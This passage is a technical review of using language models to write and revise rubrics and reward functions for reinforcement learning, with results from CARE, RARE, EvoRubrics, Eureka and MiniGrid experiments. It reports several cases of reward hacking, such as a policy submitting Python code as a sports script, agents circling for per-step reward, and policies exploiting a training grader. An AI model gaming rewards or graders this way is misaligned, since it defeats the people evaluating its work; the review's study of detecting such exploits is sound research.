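Reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research. Most of that gain probably did not depend on revising the rubric, because when Shao and colleagues trained with the initial rubric alone, the average score on three of the benchmarks was at most 2 points lower. However, the gap widened as training went on.

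Step 5 can rank trivial or vague criteria above important ones. If a share p of the answers meets a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation of its marks is √(p(1 − p)), which is highest when the answers split evenly. A criterion against invented sources that catches one answer in eight has a standard deviation of 0.33. A matter of taste that splits the eight answers evenly has a standard deviation of 0.50 and ranks higher, as does a criterion so vague that the grader marks it almost at random. The system also drops a negative criterion once it has worked and no answer has the fault, so GPT-4.1 would have to notice the fault again if it came back.

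### Choosing which criteria to replace

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious rule. It replaces a criterion only if all eight current answers get full marks on it, and it replaces at most three at a time. In one example, all eight scripts for a ghost story included every element the user requested. GPT-5.4 replaced that criterion with one about whether the ending explained the earlier events. A script that revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure then got zero, because this left the supernatural events unexplained.

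Tian and colleagues trained a small model to write video scripts and scored the results on twelve fixed measures, averaging over four random seeds. The untrained model scored 63.66 out of 100, and training with a fixed rubric for each question raised this to 71.98. Training with revised rubrics raised it to 75.80 when the revisions targeted flaws in the current scripts, and to 73.96 when they described desirable qualities.

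GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and also graded the final scripts, so it may have favoured scripts that matched its own preferences. But Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred the scripts from the revised rubrics, and so did human raters, who chose them in 38 pairs, chose the other script in 13 and were undecided in nine.

Tian and colleagues also adapted DR Tulu's method to the same task, where it scored 70.37, slightly worse than the fixed rubric. This result shows that revising a rubric doesn't always help, although script writing involves no web search, so the method could not add facts the policy had found.

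*MetaRubric* (2026) revises individual criteria in response to the policy's errors and also changes the weights of whole groups of criteria.

### A Python program in place of a sports script

Shao and colleagues give an example of a rubric being revised to address a fault in a model's answers. They trained the model repeatedly on a single request for a survey paper, and the initial rubric had only one criterion, that the answer should mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers contained Python code. GPT-4.1 added criteria penalizing irrelevant code, and the code became less common. The code may not have earned extra reward, though, since Shao and colleagues describe it as a known quirk of the Qwen model they started from.

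*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) documents a clearer case of reward hacking. A user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the relevant criterion only required "a script". The policy wrote a Python program, and the grader accepted it. CARE then added a criterion requiring a script for a sports broadcast or announcement, not a computer program.

CARE finds such loopholes by comparing the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote before training. If the policy seems to have exploited a criterion, CARE rewrites that criterion or adds a new one to counter the exploit. Otherwise, it turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

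CARE multiplies the usual score by the marks on its anti-hacking criteria, which guard against tricks and are each marked 0 or 1, so an answer that fails any of them gets zero reward. An answer that fails only one of ten equally weighted ordinary criteria still scores 0.9.

Li and colleagues tracked how often judges preferred the policy's answers to GPT-4.1's. With a fixed rubric, this win rate peaked at around step 100 and then fell. With CARE, it kept rising over 300 steps and ended at 47%. CARE also did better on three outside benchmarks. But CARE used GPT-4.1's reference answers during training and the fixed-rubric run did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revising the criteria.

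### One training run instead of many

DR Tulu's final run took 27,000 GPU hours, so a Eureka-style search with 80 candidates would take over two million if each candidate needed a run that long. Revising the rubric within a single run avoids this repeated training.

Revising the rubric during training makes it hard to tell which revisions helped. Each new criterion acts on a policy that earlier criteria have already shaped, and no second policy is trained without that criterion for comparison. The training reward is not a reliable measure of improvement because its meaning changes with the rubric. CARE's reward dipped around steps 100 and 200, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the policy being graded on stricter criteria in its next pass through the data.

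Tian and colleagues ran a controlled test of one revision by continuing training from the same saved copy of the policy twice, once with the old rubric and once with the new one. The new rubric led to higher final scores for all three types of video. This test needs only one extra branch, but repeating it for every revision would use up much of the saving.

In experiments by Rezaei and colleagues, a language model, o3-mini, compared pairs of answers, one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It looked for differences and signs of reward hacking, then added about eight criteria to a human-written rubric. In a control, o3-mini instead wrote the extra criteria from single answers by the original model, so they could not reflect anything that happened during training.

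| Rubric used in training | Score on held-out human rubrics | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, fixed | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Plus criteria from the original model's answers | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Plus criteria from pairs, current and previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

On the held-out rubrics, most of the gain came from simply having more criteria. The pairs made a much larger difference to the win rate on AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following. But adjusting for answer length shrinks the total gain from 8.6 points to 2.4, so much of it may reflect longer answers.

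Revising the rubric during training also cannot prevent a new form of reward hacking, because the rubric can change only after the policy has exploited it. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore simulates reward hacking and repairs the rubric before training begins.

### When the grader also writes the rubric

Using one model to both grade answers and write the rubric takes fewer resources, but the model is prone to the same errors in both roles. In CARE, Qwen2.5-72B grades the answers and also decides whether the policy has exploited a criterion, so the model that accepted a Python program as a script has to detect its own mistake. When Qwen had the reference answer, stronger models agreed with 95.2% of its decisions about exploitation. Without the reference answer, agreement fell to 65.3%, and the version of CARE that only repairs loopholes did worse than a fixed rubric on two of the three benchmarks.

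Shao and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they used Qwen3-8B, the model their policy started from, both to write the criteria and to do the grading. After 1,000 steps, average performance had risen by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1-mini did the grading. So the method can work without a stronger model. But the 1.3-point difference doesn't measure the effect of combining the roles, because Qwen3-8B is also weaker at both and saw only the final answers when it wrote new criteria. They also didn't test Qwen3-8B with a fixed rubric, so it's unclear how much its revisions contributed.

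Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, combine two different roles. The policy and the rubric writer share one base model, Qwen3-4B, with separate sets of trainable weights, and DeepSeek-V3.2 does the grading. The rubric writer earns a reward for criteria that separate good answers from bad ones, cover different qualities, help the policy improve its answers, and resemble an existing rubric. Another version has no existing rubric, and measures improvement with the writer's own criteria. All training used medical questions:

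| Test | Before training | Fixed rubrics | Evolving, with existing rubrics | Evolving, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (medical) | 22.5 | 27.8 | 36.6 | 34.0 |
| RaR-Medicine (medical) | 56.0 | 42.2 | 60.5 | 41.7 |
| MT-Bench, first round (general) | 7.82 | 6.04 | 7.74 | 6.55 |
| FollowBench (instructions) | 47.8 | 32.5 | 53.9 | 34.5 |

Without an existing rubric, the policy improved on HealthBench, the source of its training questions, but ended up worse than the untrained model on the other three tests. Each experiment ran only once, but the drops were large. Ding and colleagues warn that training a policy and its evaluator from the same base model may amplify biases the two share.

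Using the same model as both policy and grader carries a similar risk. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that graders tend to overrate their own outputs, especially on negative criteria. To detect such problems, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses an outside grader, a stronger model from another family, to regrade the policy's answers every 20 steps. If the training grader's scores rise while the outside grader's fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training grader.

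### Mathematics, where an answer key can rank the rewards

For questions with a known answer, developers can go back to a score-guided search like Eureka's. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Kimi K2, a language model, wrote ten reward functions in each of five rounds. The researchers added each function to three fixed rewards for correct answers and formatting, then used the combination to train a fresh copy of a small Llama model for 500 steps. They ranked the results by F1, which combines how often the answers are right with how often the model gives one in the required format, and gave Kimi K2 the ranking before it wrote the next ten.

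The fixed rewards alone gave an F1 of 0.609 and an accuracy of 43.8%. The best combination added five of the new rewards and raised F1 to 0.795 and accuracy to 66.0%. All 50 training runs took about 40 hours on one graphics card, so retraining for every candidate is practical when the model is small and the runs are short.

The score was essential for choosing among the candidates. The average F1 of the new rewards was 0.596 in the first round and 0.632 in the last, so a typical one made little difference. Three ruined training, with F1 scores below 0.18. The best single reward, with an F1 of 0.787, mainly gave the model credit for writing at least three lines of reasoning, without checking whether they were correct. A judge reading that code might well reject it for encouraging padding.

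Ahmadi and colleagues also trained with five randomly drawn rewards, got an F1 of only 0.047, and concluded that the ranked feedback drives the improvement. But this was a single draw, and it included the worst of the 50 rewards. About 72% of such draws would contain none of the three ruinous rewards. A fairer test of the feedback would compare the five rounds with 50 first drafts. The researchers also ranked the candidates on the same test questions they used for the final results. This probably makes the scores slightly too high, but the bias should be small compared with the accuracy gain of 22 percentage points.

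## Language model feedback and numerical scores compared

The main systems for searching over reward code differ in who judges the policies, and also in how many policies they train:

| System | What the judge sees | Who picks the winner | Who diagnoses faults | Number used to pick | Policies trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Fitness score of each policy | Handwritten formula | GPT-4, from a training log | Yes | 5 runs × 5 rounds × 16 = 400 |
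| Decision-Language Model | Tables of who benefited, and the reward code | Gemini | Nobody; Gemini revises the winner's code | No | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| LEARN-Opt | Recorded data from each policy | Vote of three model-written programs | The model, from its own metrics | Yes, model-written | 5 × 8 = 40 per run |
| Gran Turismo | Pairs of videos, with game data | GPT-4.1 | A person | No | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Reward Design Agent (RDA) | Video frames and a reward log | Highest average mark from GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Yes, the model's marks | 5 × 4 = 20 or 5 × 8 = 40 |

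The counts are not quite comparable. Eureka's 400 covers five separate searches of up to 80 policies each. LEARN-Opt generates an initial batch before its rounds of revision, which may bring its total to 48 per search. Its best results came from ten searches, or at least 400 policies. The 20 racing policies each had only a fifth of a full training run.

Published results rarely compare a numerical score with a language model judge on equal terms, because a search that tries 16 candidates a round has more chances to find a good reward than one that tries five. Lee and colleagues did give RDA and Eureka the same budget, and got mixed results.

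### What a judge's mistakes cost

A simple model shows how many extra candidates an imperfect judge needs. Suppose that the true quality q of the N candidates in a round follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge gives each candidate a score s on the same scale, and the correlation between s and q is ρ. If q and s are jointly normal, a candidate with score s has an expected quality of ρs. The judge picks the highest score, which on average equals m_N, the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected quality of the pick is therefore

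ρ × m_N.

m_N is 1.16 for five candidates and 1.77 for 16. A perfect judge gets the full amount, and a judge who picks at random gets 0.

Experiments usually report how often a judge orders a pair correctly, but it is easy to convert this rate into ρ. The difference in score between two candidates also has a correlation of ρ with the difference in quality. Two such normal variables have the same sign with probability

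a = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

In Gran Turismo, GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 74% of pairs, which gives a ρ of about 0.69. Its pick from five candidates then has an expected value of 0.69 × 1.16 = 0.80. Reaching 1.16 would require an m_N of 1.69, which takes about 14 candidates.

| Pairs ordered correctly | ρ | Pick from 5 | Pick from 16 | Candidates needed to reach 1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.77 | 5 |
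| 78% | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.37 | 10 |
| 74% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.21 | 14 |
| 63% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.70 | about 360 |

The last row corresponds to GPT-4.1 with video alone, a judge too weak for extra candidates to be a practical remedy. Even going from five to 14 candidates per round would add 36 short training runs to the four-round racing search, or about 72 days of machine time on top of the original 40.

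But the 74% understates the judge's accuracy, because people make mistakes too. If each person's judgement has a correlation of h with the true quality, and people err independently, the judgements of two people have a correlation of h². They agreed on 79% of pairs, which puts h at 0.88. Dividing 0.69 by 0.88 gives the model a ρ of 0.78, the second row of the table, and ten candidates are then enough. (The earlier estimate that GPT-4.1 is right about 82% of the time treated all pairs as equally hard. Here close pairs are harder, and the figure is 78%.)

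### Where the estimate fails

The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent across candidates. An error that affects every candidate equally doesn't change their order. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge recordings of agents using computers, found that even the best models share a leniency bias and mark some failed runs as successes. This bias matters when scores reach the top of the scale, because a judge that gives full marks to both a failed policy and a good one can't choose between them. A lenient judge will also end a search too early if the search stops at a fixed score.

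Errors tied to a particular trait are worse. If a judge overrates fast driving, it will tend to pick a fast car, and the next round's candidates will be revisions of that car's reward. Cars trained on those revisions will probably be fast too, so the same error recurs in every round.

Selection also favours candidates that the judge overrates. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error. With a ρ of 0.69 and five candidates, the winner will appear to be 1.69 standard deviations above average, of which 0.80 is real and 0.89 is error. With 14 candidates, the real part rises to 1.17, but the error rises to 1.31. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes a related problem, in which a proxy can correlate strongly with the intended goal on ordinary behaviour but lose that correlation under heavy optimisation. An agreement rate measured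 on typical candidates may therefore overstate agreement in the later rounds of a search.

The formula may be too pessimistic in other respects. The racing judge compares each agent with four others, so a mistake that affects only one comparison has less influence on the final ranking. The quality of real candidates also often doesn't follow a normal distribution. If most of them fail outright and one works, even a mediocre judge will probably identify it.

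### An exact score for the wrong thing

Calculating a fitness function F carries no risk of misreading a video, but the same formula applies. If F has a correlation of φ with what the user wants, picking by F is worth φ × m_N, however precisely a program calculates F. A score with a φ of 0.6 is therefore a worse guide than a judge with a ρ of 0.69. The correlation φ can fall below 1, as it did for the success test that accepted a thrown package.

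The error in F is also harder to reduce, because it is the same every time F is computed, whereas a judge's random mistakes partly cancel out over more clips or repeated questions.

An imperfect score and an imperfect judge can still help each other. If their errors are independent, the best weighted combination of the two has a correlation R with the true quality, where

R²/(1 − R²) = φ²/(1 − φ²) + ρ²/(1 − ρ²).

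If F correlates with true quality at φ = 0.6 and the judge at ρ = 0.69, combining them gives a correlation of R = 0.77. The expected quality of the pick from five candidates then rises from 0.80 with the judge alone to 0.90, in standard deviations above the mean. The gain shrinks if F and the judge share an error, as they would if F measured speed and the judge also overrated it.

### Naming the failure on sparse-reward tasks

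The formula covers only the choice of a winner. Language can also help with the revision, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it adds to a bare success rate. The main tasks come from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with sparse rewards. In DoorKey-8×8, for example, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it receives no reward until it reaches the goal.

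Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a single reward function, and PPO trains a policy on it for a trial of 500 episodes. Three fixed rules then check the results:

- If the average total reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the system warns of reward hacking.
- If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the reward is too weak.
- If the success rate has stalled after more than 1,000 episodes, it warns of a plateau. This rule can never apply in a trial of 500.

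Haiku receives its previous code, the figures from the trial, and any warnings, then writes a revision. After at most three revisions, PPO trains a new policy for 3,000 episodes.

This search has a numerical score, since the environment reports success, but the system does not use the score to choose between candidates. It follows one chain of revisions, and the third revision goes into the full training run without a trial, even if an earlier version did better. The experiment is therefore useful for studying diagnosis separately from selection.

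One fault Wang and colleagues found is *reward flooding*, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One DoorKey reward function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. In another run, Haiku's first draft gave 0.01 a step for holding the key and reached a 29% success rate in its trial. Haiku removed that reward and added a bonus for getting further across the grid, which raised the rate to 67%. After two more revisions, the full run reached 99%.

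### Whether diagnosis beats the bare success rate

Wang and colleagues varied what Haiku was told before each revision. These are the average success rates, mostly over ten runs. UnlockPickup is a harder task in which the agent must also pick up a box:

| Reward used for training | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment's own reward | 2.3% | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| Haiku's first draft | 58.3% | 31.2% | 15.8% |
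| Revised from the figures alone | 68.6% | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Revised from the figures and a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% | – |
| Revised from the figures, the list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% | 24.3% |

The full feedback works clearly better than numerical scores alone. With only the scores, the revised reward did worse than the first draft on two of the tasks. In the prompt, the model was told that the results were suboptimal and asked for something better, and the system could not go back to the earlier reward if the new one was worse.

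Most of the benefit, though, seems to come from the fixed list, which is the same in every round and contains no diagnosis. The warnings added 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, but either gain could be due to chance. Almost all of the DoorKey gain comes from one pair of runs, with success rates of 1% and 100%.

The natural next step is to put the list in the first prompt. Wang and colleagues did this, along with a complete description of the variables, and then compared each first draft with its own revisions:

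| Model | Task | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Before any feedback, Haiku's first drafts were about 21 points better than with the basic prompt on both tasks. None of the six changes after revision is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. On KeyCorridor, Opus 5 improved in four runs and stayed level in the other six. With only four changed runs, the exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.125, however large the improvements are.

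Another control selected rewards by success rate. Haiku wrote two rewards, the system kept the better one, and Haiku wrote two revisions of it from the figures without any warnings. The system then trained fully on the best of the four. This control reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, while the diagnostic version reached 94.6% and 46.5% with the same number of model calls and training episodes. The differences could be due to chance, but they give no evidence that the diagnostic version, which used warnings without selection, is better.

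Drawing three first drafts and keeping the best also worked well on DoorKey, with a success rate of 92.3%. Selecting with a reliable score should give almost exactly this rate if each draft either works or fails. If 58.3% of drafts work, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.417³, or 92.7%.

### Lucky training runs

An exact score can still be a poor guide to a reward's quality, because it measures one policy, which may have trained well by chance. Wang and colleagues tested each of five rewards with five random seeds on four tasks and estimated how much of the variation in performance came from the choice of reward. The share was 96% on DoorKey and 50% on KeyCorridor, but 19% for a robot arm reaching for a target and 7% for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

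The square root of this share is the correlation ρ between one run's score and the reward's average performance, which is about 0.98 on DoorKey, 0.71 on KeyCorridor, 0.44 for the arm and 0.27 for Hopper. On Hopper, then, a perfect score from a single run would be weaker evidence about the reward than GPT-4.1's verdicts are about racing agents. These shares are very uncertain (Hopper's could be anywhere from 0 to 63%). Someone who only wants a good policy can keep a lucky one, but if the reward has to work again in a new training run, it makes sense to retrain with the leading candidates before choosing.

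### When the diagnosis is wrong

In a smaller test with three runs per version, removing the reward-hacking rule raised the success rate on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The rule had probably been raising false alarms, because the meaning of its 0.5 threshold depends on the scale of the reward, which Haiku chooses. One of Haiku's DoorKey rewards gave 0.5 for each milestone, so an agent that found the key and opened the door but missed the goal would receive about 1 and could trigger the warning, even though it had done most of the task.

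The same rule failed on two running tasks, which have no finish line. The recorded success rate was always zero, while the total reward was around 2,000 on one of them, so the system warned of reward hacking in every round. Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On Hopper, the final policies scored 525, compared with 882 for policies trained on the simulator's own reward for the same number of episodes. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether the total reward is falling or has stalled. This stopped the false alarms but brought no clear improvement.

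A selection step would have limited the damage by discarding any revision that made the policy worse and keeping the earlier version. Eureka has such a step, which is why it tolerates wrong explanations.

### Choosing between a score, a mixture and a judge

If a trusted score takes little compute, it should be used to choose the final reward. Language feedback is still useful for revising the candidates, as Eureka's 28.6% drop without its component log suggests. It also costs little, with all the model calls in the test of Haiku, Opus and DeepSeek estimated at $9.49. A score that a program can read during training can also save computing time. Cardenoso and Caarls cite ORSO, which uses such scores to decide which candidate rewards get more of a limited training budget.

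Many robot tasks have a partial score, such as a test of whether the package reached its target. It seems best to apply the test first and then use a language model to choose among the policies that pass. Adding the test result and a score from the model is riskier, because a high score for delivery can make up for throwing the package. If no policy passes, the model's scores for each stage of the task can show which one came closest. The test should still count in the selection, because a policy can follow most of the instructions without finishing the task.

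Without a score, the judge has to choose each round's winner, and it should compare that winner with the previous round's winner. If a person has only a little time to help, the racing results suggest spending it on diagnosis. The first prompt should list known mistakes in any case.

### Writing a rough fitness function anyway

Michel Ma and colleagues argue that a fitness function is not necessarily simpler to design than the reward. This is convincing if the function has to capture everything that matters about sporting driving. But they graded their final agents with limits on two simple measures, contact time and time off the track. Someone who just wanted a good racing agent could have applied the same limits to every candidate during the search.

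LEARN-Opt's results also support writing a metric, since its average results were better and more consistent with the human-written one on two of the five tasks. Under the formula for combining signals, adding even a rough score with a φ of 0.5 raises a judge's ρ from 0.69 to 0.74. This helps nearly as much as adding a sixth candidate to each round, which would take about eight days of machine time in the racing search.

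A rough reward can also help as a starting point. Ma and colleagues started Eureka from human-written rewards on several of the two-handed tasks and got better results than with either the human rewards alone or ordinary Eureka, even where the human reward was poor.

A numerical score can be hard to compute. Cardenoso and Caarls wanted to score the Ant by its forward speed, but Eureka's code for the simulator didn't give them easy access to it, so they had to rebuild the calculation from internal parts of the environment. A search that maximises a rough score will also find policies that exploit gaps in the score. Using the score as a limit reduces this risk, because a policy gains nothing by going far beyond it. But the limit has to be loose enough to allow for what the score cannot measure. For example, a timer for contact between cars doesn't record who caused the contact, so a strict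 limit would also reject an agent that other cars keep hitting.

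## When a language model's judgement of outcomes is reliable

Without a trusted score, a search depends on its judge's accuracy, which varies widely among language models and tasks. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models which of two images was closer to a goal, with 100 questions per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best overall, was right 91% of the time about balancing a pole but only 70% about moving a glass of water. Gemma 3 did little better than guessing on any task. CLIP, an image-matching model, was right only 7% of the time about opening a drawer.

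### The report has to contain the fault

In one test by Chen and colleagues, an agent had to move clockwise around a closed loop. A still image shows where the agent is but not which way it is going, so no model can tell from one image whether it is moving clockwise. Scoring positions doesn't help either, because each position would need a higher score than the one before it, and after a full lap the starting point would need a higher score than itself. Agents trained on such scores failed. Chen and colleagues then trained a network to compare the current view with an earlier one, and with this reward the agent learned the task.

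A fixed camera can cause similar problems, because a flat image from one position may not show which of two robot states is better (Müller and Kudenko, 2026, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*). A more capable model would have the same difficulty with these images, and with the Decision-Language Model's tables, which gave each group's share but no totals.

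A simple way to test the report the model will see is to show it to people. If they can find a fault in the full simulator data but not in the report, the report needs another camera angle, more frames or an extra column of numbers.

### The model has to see the fault

Models can still miss things that are plainly visible. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right over repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The exam started from questions that at least one of five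 models had got wrong, so a random set of easy questions would produce fewer errors.

Consistency matters because a search depends on so many judgements. For the box-pushing task, Reward Design Agent uses seven subtasks and three recorded runs per policy, so four candidates require 84 marks in a round. If each mark is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, a round has two or three wrong marks on average, and only 8% of rounds have none. A few scattered errors will rarely change the winner, but misreading the same kind of contact in every run could.

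*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on a task closer to reward search. The models scored 2,831 videos of real robots from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). GPT-5's scores were off by 0.81 points on average and Gemini 3 Pro's by 0.85. Always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 if the five scores were equally common.

Errors varied widely around the averages, depending on the robot and scene. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another. A model's general ability was also a poor guide to its accuracy, since the smaller GPT-5 mini had a lower overall error than GPT-5. The lowest overall error, 0.67, came from a model with only 8 billion parameters that the researchers had trained on scored robot videos.

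The researchers created many of this benchmark's failures artificially, by cutting a video of a success short or pairing it with a different instruction. Errors were larger, at 1.03 for GPT-5 and 1.23 for Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,000 recordings from RoboArena, where robots had failed naturally and people had scored them. A judge in a reward search evaluates natural failures like these. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that perception was still a weak point in late 2026.

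Switching to another model does not always help. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models all failed on 461 of 2,876 questions (16%) in each of three runs. GPT-6 Astra, tested later, came first or joint first on 14 of 21 visual abilities but behind Qwen 3.8 Max on colour perception. The best model overall may therefore be the wrong choice for judging a particular fault. Where a simulator can supply exact positions and contacts, it makes sense to include them in the report, as the racing experiment did.

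### The instruction has to settle which outcome is better

Müller and Kudenko give an example of two robots opening a door. One has moved the door further but lost its grip on the handle, while the other still has a firm grip but has moved the door less. Either could reasonably count as closer to the goal, so a model that disagrees with the researchers' label isn't necessarily wrong. The "technically challenged" command for the Decision-Language Model was ambiguous in the same way.

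People also disagree when the criterion is vague. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten researchers score 135 proposals for AI safety research written by a language model. When the researchers worked alone, their preferences between two proposals agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among the revised preferences that they held with strong confidence.

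According to Anthropic's summary of the project, the benchmark concentrates on cases where people agree. A reward search can't limit itself to those cases, because it has to choose among whatever policies it has trained. If people who know the task disagree about many of the pairs being compared, the person who wrote the instruction should say which quality matters more before the search continues, since a better model can't make that decision for them.

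### Scores, pairs and the order of the options

RL-VLM-F uses comparisons because direct scores tend to be noisy. Scores can also change during training. Chen and colleagues trained a network on a model's preferences and used it to score the same expert demonstration after 512,000 and 942,000 steps, and the two sets of scores differed substantially. A network that scored the change from one moment to the next gave more consistent results. Adding such comparisons to the reward raised the success rate at milking a cow in Minecraft from 50% to 95%, although with only three random seeds.

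Comparing outcomes in pairs is not always much better than scoring them separately. On the final set of research proposals, Claude Fable 5 chose the experts' favourite 60% of the time when it saw both proposals together, and 58% when it scored each one separately. If a search uses scores, a scale of progress seems better than pass or fail. In simulated robot tasks, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found that policies learned much faster from a model that predicted progress on a five-point scale than from one that predicted only success or failure.

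When a language model compares two options, their order can affect its verdict. Swapping two research proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged the two orders, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to be the least accurate. A large order effect may therefore mean that the model has little other basis for its judgement.

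Müller and Kudenko's data show how much swapping the order of two images can help. They asked Ovis2, a fairly small vision-language model, about every pairing of 100 images in both orders. On a button-pressing task, Ovis2 chose the second image 81% of the time and was right in 59% of the 10,000 comparisons. Each consistent pair includes one choice of the first image, because the preferred image comes first in one order and second in the other. Ovis2 chose the first image 1,906 times, so at most 1,906 of the 4,950 pairs (39%) were consistent.

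If Ovis2 chose the second image both times in all the other 3,044 pairs, each of those pairs produced one right answer and one wrong one. That leaves 2,896 of the 5,940 right answers for the consistent pairs, or two for each of 1,448 pairs. Ovis2 would then have been right on 1,448 of the 1,906 consistent pairs, or 76%. The same calculation gives 91% for a window-opening task, but only 13% of the pairs were consistent there.

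If the model's verdict changes when the order of the two outcomes is swapped, the search should treat them as tied. A verdict that stays the same can still be wrong if the model has misunderstood the scene. On a drawer-opening task, only about a third of the consistent verdicts were right.

### The judge has to know the subject

Some faults are visible only to someone who knows what good work looks like. *TASTE* tests this knowledge on research proposals, not trained policies, so its accuracy figures don't carry over directly to reward search. Baig and colleagues used researchers' judgements to select 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly better. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, did so 60% of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With 92 pairs, the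 margin of error on the 60% is about ten points, so even the upper end, 70%, is below the estimate for experienced researchers.

One cause of the errors could easily affect reward design too. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and the scoring guide told both people and models not to focus on how closely the proposal addressed the question, but the models still gave this too much weight. Removing the question from the prompt raised their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. A model judging robot behaviour could similarly favour a policy that follows the literal wording of an instruction over one that does what the user wanted.

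More reasoning consistently helped only Fable 5, which improved from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. Examples of researchers' preferences helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5, and the models often used them to derive shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* argues in a comment that the test underestimates both people and models, because the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web.

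Models do much better when they can run experiments and see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, read the results and decided what to try next, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computation (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

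The two benchmarks measure different things, so their results don't conflict. Choosing between untested reward functions is more like judging proposals, while revising a reward after seeing the trained policy is more like running experiments. This is another reason to show a judge the outcomes as well as the code. But the *TasteVal* experiments also produced measurable results, and a search without a fitness function may have nothing comparable to correct a wrong interpretation.

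### Why false passes matter more

A judge can pass a policy that has failed or fail one that has succeeded. The difference matters for a search that selects on the judge's verdict, but the average error in *RoboReward* doesn't show it, because a score two points too high counts the same as one two points too low.

Suppose that 10% of candidates do the task properly and that a round has 16 candidates. Here are two invented judges:

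| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failed policies that it passes | 5% | 20% |
| Good policies that it fails | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that a policy it passes is good | 64% | 35% |
| Chance that a round has no good policy that it passes | 26% | 20% |

On a test with equal numbers of good and failed policies, both judges would be right 87.5% of the time. But in the search, failed policies are nine times as common as good ones, so the lenient judge picks many more wrong winners. The strict judge rejects more good policies, but this only slightly raises the chance that a round has no usable winner, in which case the search can train more candidates. If a failed policy passes, the next round builds on a reward that doesn't work, or the search stops too early.

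This advantage depends on good policies being rare. If most candidates succeed, even a lenient judge will usually pick a good one. A judge that rejects every candidate is useless because it gives the search no basis for choosing.

Models may tend to be lenient, as *OSReward* found in judges of agents that use computers. An experiment in *RoboReward* suggests that one possible cause is a lack of failures in the training data. Most collections of robot videos show successful demonstrations, so Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained one version of their smaller model without the artificial failures. Its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, although its error on the RoboArena recordings hardly changed. Every demonstration in its training data had the top score, so most of the additional errors were probably high marks for failed attempts.

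### Limiting the damage from noisy preferences

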